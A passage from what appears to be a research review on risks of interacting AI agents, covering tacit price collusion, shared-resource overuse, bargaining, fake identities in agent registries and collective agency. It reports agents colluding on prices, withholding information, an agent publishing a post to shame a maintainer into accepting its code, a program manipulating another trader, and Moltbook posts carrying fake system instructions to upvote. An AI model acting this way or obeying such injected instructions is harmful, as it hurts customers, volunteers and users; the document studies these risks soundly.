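Agents that think alike can also make prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) simulated a market where an asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As agents replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent the same misleading commentary, which put the true value 25–30% below the figure the agents could see. When agents did all the trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline.

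This second test was close to a worst case because the commentary appeared in every round and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, and the market had no better-informed traders to correct the price. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites experiments at the Federal Reserve in which agents followed the crowd less than people did. It also describes a simulation in which a trading program learned to manipulate another trader through social media posts, raising its profit by about 50%.

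Agents may also carry a crash from one market to another. An agent that loses money on cryptocurrency could sell shares to cover the loss, and if one exchange pauses trading, the agent might sell on another. This is plausible, but researchers have not yet measured it in agents.

Agents already trade with real money. Wang and Saxena report that the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026, and that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the financial services committee of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about agents' herding and correlated trades. Neither the warning nor the questions show that agents have caused a crash. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a research review, calls such crashes plausible but notes a lack of studies on the combined effect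 of many agents on a market.

**The evidence grade for spirals and crashes is "observed in a comparable older system."** Simple pricing programs caused the Amazon spiral, and automated trading drove the Flash Crash. Language-model agents can form the same kind of loop, but so far they have caused crashes only in simulations.

### How sellers can collude without an agreement

Stable prices can harm customers too, if they are stable because no seller dares to undercut the others. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have made no agreement.

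In an experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers each earn 20 per round (in hundredths of Lee's units) if they all charge the price a monopoly would choose. A seller that undercuts the other three earns 34 and leaves each of them with 8. If all four compete, each earns 8. The table assumes that retaliation means a permanent return to competition.

| A seller's choice | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
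|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the high price | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Undercut, and rivals retaliate | 34 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Undercut, and rivals do nothing | 34 | 34 | 34 | 102 |

Undercutting brings 14 extra once but costs 12 in every later round, so it pays only for a seller that cares little about the future. If the rounds continue indefinitely, keeping the high price is better for any seller that values next round's profit at 54% or more of this round's:

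minimum patience = (34 − 20) ÷ (34 − 8) ≈ 0.54

The sellers must also be able to notice a price cut, or they cannot punish it. They do not need to talk to one another, which creates a legal problem because, as Lee notes, competition law generally requires an agreement.

### Pricing programs that learn to collude

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that learning programs can collude tacitly without being told to. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, records how profitable each one is in each situation and gradually comes to favour the most profitable. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while before both returned to high prices. But Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit the resulting programs, so many economists doubted that such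 collusion would matter in practice.

Language models can set prices without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or retaliating.

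Prices ended above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to a monopoly's. Instructions that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They returned to earlier points in the simulation, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and ran the next step again. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of a monopoly's markup. They had also erased the agent's other notes, so the new sentence may not explain the whole increase.

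When the experiment was repeated with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

### Different models, more sellers and changing demand

The effect is weaker with some models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that stressed profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive price.

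In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers. Their agents ran on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and "patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
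| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion would often fail in real markets, where sellers differ and may be numerous. However, Lee found that agents could keep prices well above the competitive level even with four in each market. The experiment used the cheapest model from each of four companies. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition, and their average price was more than 40% above the competitive level. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and four of DeepSeek's model captured 24%.

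On average, markets with a mix of models were not significantly more competitive than markets with a single model. Two Claude and two Gemini agents captured 92% of the extra profit, but one agent from each company captured only 2%. A regulator who simply required sellers to use different models could therefore raise prices, depending on which models the sellers chose.

The software around the model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of identical products. Customers always chose the cheaper one, so competition would normally drive prices close to cost. Agents that saw every past price and set a new one each round kept prices high, while agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined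 only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

The effect of changing demand is harder to assess. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) criticises earlier studies, including Fish and colleagues', for leaving out random changes in demand. Fish and colleagues did test such changes and found that prices stayed high, but by their formula the changes moved sales by only about 4% when both sellers charged 1.80. Each seller could also see its rival's exact price, so it never had to guess whether a drop in sales came from weaker demand or a secret discount. Keppo and colleagues' result for unequal data suggests that hiding prices would do more to weaken collusion.

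### High prices without retaliation

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) raises the strongest objection to these experiments, which is that a high price does not prove collusion because the sellers may be bad at pricing. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. Even a seller that maximizes only its immediate profit will partly follow a price cut, so they looked for a larger response.

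Of nine pricing agents given only written instructions, just one, GPT-5.2, retaliated when a competitor cut its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, but prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions. In most other cases, high prices came from crude rules that ignored the market. For example, many agents changed their prices relative to costs when the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten, which changed only the currency unit.

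Lee's results support the objection. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini agents lowered their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. In 14 of 20 markets run by GPT-5 nano, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt sellers as well as customers. Those agents kept their prices close to one another's without calculating profits, much like the two programs on Amazon.

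Retaliation can still arise by accident. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. When two copies then competed, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Competing firms that bought the same pricing agent could unknowingly create the same situation.

Researchers disagree about how much retaliation matters. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) reserves the word "collusion" for cases in which two or more parties behave uncompetitively. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices are likely to last longer if rivals retaliate, because retaliation makes undercutting less profitable. If nobody retaliates, a firm can profit by undercutting,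 so a better pricing agent or a new competitor may bring prices down.

Garra's tests of three remedies also support adding new competitors. A warning in the agents' instructions reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that set its prices at random lowered prices further.

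### Collusion outside the laboratory

The best real-world evidence comes from older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two competing firms, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits tacit collusion better than it fits the software helping each firm run its business, but it does not show that the programs retaliated.

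Companies have also started to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues list the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. In an open ecosystem, agents could communicate with each other as well as watch prices. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs test in which agents communicated to collude, which would be explicit rather than tacit collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how a platform and its sellers could separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

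Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Fish and colleagues report that another official, Daniel Glad, said in May 2026 that companies must understand how their pricing technology works, and that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Companies may find that standard hard to meet. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment.

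The evidence grade for tacit collusion is **observed in a comparable older system**. This grade is less secure than the one for crashes because it rests mainly on higher margins at German petrol stations. Language-model agents have kept prices high in many experiments but have rarely retaliated when a rival undercut them.

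## Conflict between agents and overuse of shared resources

Collusion between sellers harms their customers, but agents can also do harm by failing to cooperate, even if each one serves its principal faithfully. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user gets a choice of restaurants for free. If every assistant does this, the restaurants look full, latecomers cannot book, and many tables stand empty that evening. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so.

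### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent decides how much to catch every month, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. At that rate, each agent catches 120 tons over a year.

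Suppose one agent takes 11 tons instead. The lake then refills only to 98 tons, so the group must catch 2 tons less the next month to restore it, or 0.4 tons less per agent. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains a net 0.6 tons, but the group loses a net 1 ton.

Every agent faces the same temptation. If all five take 11 tons and nobody cuts back, the lake is empty in four months.

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left |
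|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 39 tons instead of 120. An agent that predicts this cannot prevent it alone. If it leaves five extra tons in the lake, they become ten, but it gets only two of them if the agents share equally.

### When agents want the same thing and still fail

In miscoordination, by contrast, no agent gains from the failure. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both were trying to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Agreeing on one rule would solve this problem because neither driver would have a reason to break it. The agents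 sharing the lake would need more than an agreement to take 10 tons, because each could still gain by taking 11.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models communicate better, but conflict may get worse as agents become more capable of pursuing selfish aims.

Agents given a shared goal do not always cooperate, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten copies of a model on tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so most of its shortfall came from agents not sharing information.

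Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3-mini also withheld information, because it completed only 17% when software sent its requests automatically. But it had done much better when it sent the requests itself, so the flood of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

### What language models do with a shared resource

The original GovSim tests covered 15 models and three resources: the lake, a pasture and a river. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, while most models exhausted it within a month or two. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk to one another. Adding a newcomer that cared only about its own profit reduced GPT-4o's successes from 8 to 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

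Newer models still fail in similar tests. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a simulation where five agents shared a lake. The lake could sustainably supply 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35 in total, but the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in just 52.5% of runs. When the sustainable supply fell to 28 units, no group did.

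*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) reports a similar threshold. Four agents produced electricity by day and drew on a shared reserve at night. They could not communicate, and their instructions were to keep their own power on. Groups running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed, but drained it when they needed 10% or 20% more than that.

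Selfishness alone does not explain this result. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to the future. The agents therefore left their users worse off than if those users had acted selfishly but patiently.

Unequal power can make cooperation more fragile. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four GPT-5 agents with equal power preserved a shared fund in all five runs. When one agent could act last and take everything that remained, the fund collapsed in all five. GPT-4o agents preserved it in both versions. Borah's game is easier than GovSim because it pays each agent a quarter of whatever remains in the fund, so an agent that takes an extra unit immediately loses three-quarters of the benefit. GPT-5's perfect score with equal power therefore does not show that models have improved since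 2024.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

Agents can also conflict over how to divide the gains from a deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) paired nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products, from electronics to homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Buyers had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The agents could haggle for up to 30 rounds.

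Compared with negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, buyers that used a weaker model (GPT-3.5 or a small version of Qwen2.5) against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more, and sellers that used one received 7–14% less. The second figure measures the fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings, and profit would fall much further. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price reduces the profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate these figures.

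A bad price mostly moves money from one principal to the other, but other failures were worse than making no deal. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% or less for six of the nine models. Some buyer agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. Others kept haggling long after the seller had named its final price.

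These models are old, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found that more capable models gained more from supply contracts and were better at avoiding ones that left them worse off.

### Threats and mistaken commitments

Some agents may bargain with threats. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an agent could threaten to reveal private information or to disable another agent's systems. People often ignore a threat that would also hurt whoever carried it out, but software can make such a threat believable by binding the agent to act on it. An agent can also protect itself by binding itself to refuse demands, since there is little point in extorting an agent that cannot give in.

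Commitments can cause harm when they are incompatible or triggered by mistake. Suppose a service is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the provider $60, so any price in between benefits both. If the buyer's agent has committed to pay no more than $70 and the provider's agent to accept no less than $90, the buyer and provider lose a combined gain of $40. An agent committed to retaliating against attacks might mistake a burst of ordinary requests for an attack and cut off a supplier, whose own agent then retaliates.

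Simulations give some reason to worry about escalation. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight countries. All five of the tested models escalated conflicts to some degree, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available.

### How competition can reward exploitation

Exploitative agents can become common without anyone designing them to exploit, because users may choose the assistants that earn more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players who cooperate earn 3 points each. A player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. If both betray, each earns 1. A user who compares two assistants after a betrayal sees only that one earned 5 points and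 the other none. Users can choose between models that differ in how often they cooperate, as the study found that Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's between 8% and 57%.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when users copy successful AI setups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games, under instructions either to be selfish or to help the group. Each of 512 simulated users then repeatedly compared results with another user, and was more likely to copy the other's setup if it had earned more. The table shows where the population settled. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

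| Game | Group size | Users with helpful agents | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Contributing to a public good | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Much of the difference between small and large groups comes from how much a contributor gets back. The public goods game doubles each contribution and splits it equally among the group's members. An agent that contributes $1 gets back 50 cents in a group of four, but only 3 cents in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of helpful agents by chance, and other agents copy them because they do well.

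The simulation leaves out much that supports cooperation among people. Its agents could not talk, recognise one another or build a reputation, and its users judged an assistant only by its earnings. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites contrary evidence from research in which people who delegated their decisions to artificial agents were more likely to prevent a shared loss.

### Overloading what people maintain

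The clearest real cases involve resources that people provide for free. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned that demand for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated programs were collecting images for AI models (The Signpost, 2025). Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, a bot caused roughly three and a half times as much of that traffic as a person.

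According to slides from Wikimedia, people tend to read popular pages, which the foundation stores on servers close to readers. Crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk, visit everything, so more of their requests reach the main data centres.

Smaller sites have suffered more. Willis and colleagues mention code-hosting sites that crawlers accidentally knocked offline. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, Weinberg (2025) found that bots had disrupted many online heritage collections, and that most of their operators did not notice the traffic until it caused problems.

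A crawler that only downloads pages is simpler than an agent, but the incentive to overuse the resource is the same as at the lake, because the crawler's operator gets the data while the site pays for the traffic. An outage harms a site's readers. That harm would become systemic if many public sites closed or shut out the public, but these reports do not show that happening.

Volunteers' time is also a shared resource. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching matplotlib, a widely used charting library. People submitted some of it, and agents submitted some on their own.

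Willison (2026) reports that in February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, and that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the project, rejected it. The project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

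The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, according to a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The operator called the agent a social experiment and had left it running for six days after the attack. The operator's anonymous account is not enough to establish how much of the idea for the attack came from the agent. The attack harmed Shambaugh, but it did not spread beyond one person and one project.

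### Rules, prices and limits

People solved many such problems long before AI agents existed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Reid and colleagues recommend similar measures, along with enforceable quotas, for agents that share a pool of paid requests to an online service.

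Prices can limit overuse even if agents remain selfish. A deposit on each restaurant booking would make it expensive to reserve every table in town. At the lake, an agent gains 0.6 tons by catching one more ton, so a charge worth more than that gain would make the extra catch unprofitable.

All these solutions need someone who can enforce them, and in an open environment there may be nobody. Voluntary restraint is a poor substitute. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that hold back will lose out to those that do not. A free quota for each user also fails if one operator can pose as a thousand users. Charging for each request avoids that problem because the operator pays for every request under any identity, but it would also exclude some of the people a free public site is meant to serve.

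Agents might manage shared resources by writing their own rules. When Rehm let them propose laws and vote on them, the share of groups that survived intact with a plentiful lake rose from 52.5% to 75%, although the increase could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, laws barely helped. Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but these laws passed only 1.6% of the time when the ballot identified the member. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start worked better, raising survival from 2.5% to 27.5%.

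**The evidence for overuse of shared resources is graded "observed in a comparable older system", and the evidence for costly conflict between agents is graded "shown only in experiments".** Crawlers have overloaded public websites. Agents have added to volunteers' work, but the reports do not separate the work caused by agents from the work caused by people using AI. The matplotlib case was a conflict between an agent and a person, so it does not raise the grade for conflict between agents.

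## Fake identities, manufactured agreement and control of shared infrastructure

An operator that poses as a thousand users can get around the limits on free use and outvote everyone else wherever agents rely on votes, ratings or majority decisions. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a Microsoft Research paper, named this attack and showed why it is hard to prevent.

### Why identities are hard to count

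Douceur considered a network whose members know one another only through messages, with no trusted authority to certify identities. A member can test a newcomer directly or rely on existing members to vouch for it.

A direct test for fake identities gives each identity a task that one party could not easily do twice at once, such as solving a mathematical puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with a thousand times as much computing power as that member can pass as a thousand members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by using the same computer to solve the puzzle for one identity after another.

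Vouching fails once an attacker controls enough members to approve newcomers. For example, if a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker that gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

Douceur concluded that only a central authority can reliably prevent the attack in a large network. An open environment has none, and the tests websites use to keep out software make little sense on a platform built for agents. Moltbook introduced one in early February 2026, but *When Agents Talk* reports that a language model can solve it.

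### How to fake a good reputation

Suppose an agent that sells translations has ten honest ratings averaging 40 out of 100, and buyers' agents deal only with sellers that average at least 90. The seller's owner opens 50 more accounts and uses each to give the agent a rating of 100:

new average = (10 × 40 + 50 × 100) ÷ 60 = 90

Buyers now see 60 reviewers who appear to be independent, most of whom give the agent high ratings. A rule against rating one's own agent would not help, because nothing links the 50 fake accounts to the owner.

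Something similar has happened in registries that follow ERC-8004, an open standard for listing and rating agents on blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains from January to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews. They estimated the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Even at 5.5 cents each, the 50 false ratings would cost the seller only $2.75.

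The standard also sets no sensible limit on the size of a rating. A single rating of 590 would lift the translation agent's average from 40 to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would cut the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 existing ratings. Buyers could ignore such extreme ratings, but ordinary ones can also distort an agent's average. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single rating of 100 would move the median rated agent above a threshold of 90 on all three blockchains.

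Xiong and colleagues then looked for reviewers that behaved like coordinated false identities.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

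An honest rating service might also use many accounts, so coordinated behaviour does not prove fraud. The suspect reviews may have misled few buyers, because only 3–15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid listing that offered a service. But on two of the three blockchains, a buyer's agent that trusted the average score would have been relying mostly on suspect reviews.

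The standard's designers anticipated some of this. In the specification, they warn against averaging everyone's reviews and expect buyers to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues point out that the system for rating reviewers does not exist yet. If it only counted endorsements, attackers could fake those too.

Attackers can also recruit real accounts. *When Agents Talk* describes two Moltbook accounts, probably run by one person, that posted 1,884 friendly greetings containing fake system instructions to upvote and follow. Any agent that obeyed would have added a real account's vote to the false ones. Moderators have little time to react to such campaigns. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that 98% of the coordinated episodes it detected on Moltbook lasted less than a day.

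### False agreement

When agents discuss a question before deciding, an attacker may need only one identity. Reid and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kraidia and colleagues, who added one persuasive adversarial agent to a group debate. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group shifted towards a false answer.

Adding honest agents may do little to limit an adversary's influence. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compared agents that talked only to an adversary with groups of ten that contained one adversary. The adversary wrote half the messages in each pair but a tenth in each group. When asked privately what they believed, agents in the groups still gave the false answer only slightly less often than agents in the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents gave it more often in groups. The comparison used only 30 questions per model, so small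 differences could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that agents give too much weight to confidence. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three non-adversarial models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok was one of the less accurate models, but it persuaded Qwen to change its verdict 324 times and changed its own in only 1.3% of cases. An attacker could exploit this tendency by building an agent that never backs down.

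More capable models may not solve this, because they could help both the attacker and the target. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were harder to persuade, but also became much more persuasive when they shared their reasoning.

If agents had to answer before seeing each other's answers, an adversary would not be able to persuade them. But the group would then have to count votes, so an adversary could again gain influence by creating false identities. Checking the answer against an outside source, where one exists, avoids both problems and can also catch mistakes that similar models share.

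### Conventions that are hard to change

Some agreements last long after the conversation that produced them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how this happens in groups of 24 agents. In each game, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. The agents remembered their last five games and were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

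Matches were rare at first, but every group eventually settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. The agents needed no leader because they tended to keep a letter that had worked and drop one that had failed. As a result, a letter that became slightly more common also became more likely to succeed.

The groups also favoured particular letters, even when individual agents did not. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with no preference. But they reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and this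 lead grew as they encountered M more often. Testing only a single agent's first choice would have missed the bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share of the group needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25%. Overturning the letter a group naturally favoured always took more agents than overturning the other one. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter without outside pressure.

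The 2% figure is one agent in a group of 48, so a single stubborn agent could sometimes change what the whole group did. However, the Llama 3 70B agents had a shorter memory and a different time limit, so the two extremes are not strictly comparable.

Critics have argued that these results would look the same if the models were repeating what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the research but accepts that more work is needed. If the critics are right, agents might behave differently in situations their training data do not describe.

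Choosing between two letters is harmless, but other conventions could do harm. For example, agents might come to accept a badge from one registry as proof of honesty. An agent that demanded better proof would find few partners, so each agent would have a reason to keep accepting the badge even after fraudsters learned to obtain it. The experiment makes it plausible that such a convention could form without anyone choosing it, but its agents met at random, all used the same model and had no money at stake.

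### Early advantages that grow

An agent may also gain influence simply by being early, depending on how buyers choose. Suppose two agents do equally good work, but one has 11 good reviews and the other has 10. If every buyer's agent chooses the seller with the most reviews, the first gets every future job. If buyers instead choose in proportion to the number of reviews, the first can expect to get about 52% of future jobs.

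Money could have a similar effect. Agents on stronger models tend to get better deals, and their owners could spend the extra earnings on still better models. Reid and colleagues attribute this argument to Tomašev and colleagues, who suggest that agents could eventually use their earnings to buy computing power and become more capable. Nobody has shown the full cycle, in which earnings pay for better models that then earn more.

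Controlling a registry would give agents even more power, because new agents rely on it to learn whom to trust and which tools to install. Established agents could promote tools that favour them or give one another good ratings, and later agents would treat the result as normal.

In the ERC-8004 registries, the top 1% of accounts own 58.5% of the registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. These shares don't necessarily reflect concentrated control, because some large accounts belong to platforms that register agents for other people. One account associated with the platform Nookplot passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 registrations to different addresses. The review system on BNB Smart Chain, where 76 accounts wrote all 29,444 reviews, is a better example of concentrated influence, though it is not evidence of agents taking control for themselves.

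Agents have started to build small pieces of infrastructure. Reid and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, the public experiment where agents searched for an invented contact list, created a public contact page with files that help other agents find them and joined outside registries. This is far from capturing shared infrastructure, which Reid and colleagues say nobody has yet observed at scale.

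A registry's operator could limit early advantages by capping scores, letting old reviews expire or showing newcomers to some buyers. These measures work only while the operator is independent of the agents that benefit from existing scores.

### Proving who is who

Reid and colleagues recommend two measures against false identities. Proof of personhood gives each person at most one basic credential. Principal binding links every agent to the person or organisation behind it. The 50 accounts that praised the translation agent would all be linked to its owner, and the registry could ignore them. A company could still run 50 agents, but the registry would not count them as 50 independent opinions.

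The technical standards for such credentials already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check them.

Even a perfect credential system would not stop every attack. People could rent out their credentials, and attackers could take over other people's agents. Reid and colleagues cite work by Cui and Du in which a few compromised agents pulled a debate towards the attacker's answer. Each of those agents could have had a genuine, separate owner.

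Identity checks for agents could seriously harm privacy. If an agent showed the same credential everywhere, a site where it asked about an illness and a site where it applied for jobs could combine their records on its user. Political dissidents and whistleblowers would have particular reason to avoid such a system. Existing checks also often rely on government documents, phone numbers or payment cards, which exclude people who lack them.

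Some networks relied on internet addresses to tell computers apart, and Douceur noted in 2002 that a proposed privacy feature that made addresses harder to track would also weaken that check. But false identities can themselves threaten privacy. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* explains that an attacker who runs many computers in an anonymity network such as Tor can generally find out who started a connection.

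A compromise would be to give each person a different pseudonym on every platform. Platforms could then limit each person to one account without being able to combine their records. But someone expelled from one platform for fraud could join another with a clean record.

Another approach is to let anyone create identities but limit what they can gain from them. AgentValve does this for payments through links of trust between agents. If honest agents are willing to risk a total of $50 on a fraudster's accounts, adding a thousand more accounts does not raise that limit. The fraudster can still take the $50, and an honest newcomer that nobody trusts yet cannot earn much. For small payments, this seems better than requiring everyone to prove who they are, but large or irreversible payments may justify an identity check.

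False identities and reputation manipulation have been **observed among AI agents in use**. Coordinated accounts have distorted Moltbook and live agent registries, although the losses are unknown. Conventions that resist change and false agreement caused by a persuasive adversary have been **shown only in experiments**. The capture of shared infrastructure by agents is **argued only**.

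## Agents that organise among themselves for ends no one set

Many separate agents can start to act as one group, with goals or abilities that no single member has and no principal assigned. This is called collective agency. It is the reverse of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

A group of agents can do work that none of its members could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and a fourth assigns these jobs and combines the results. Shared memory, such as the notes that agents left on a public wiki, also lets a group work on something for longer than any member runs.

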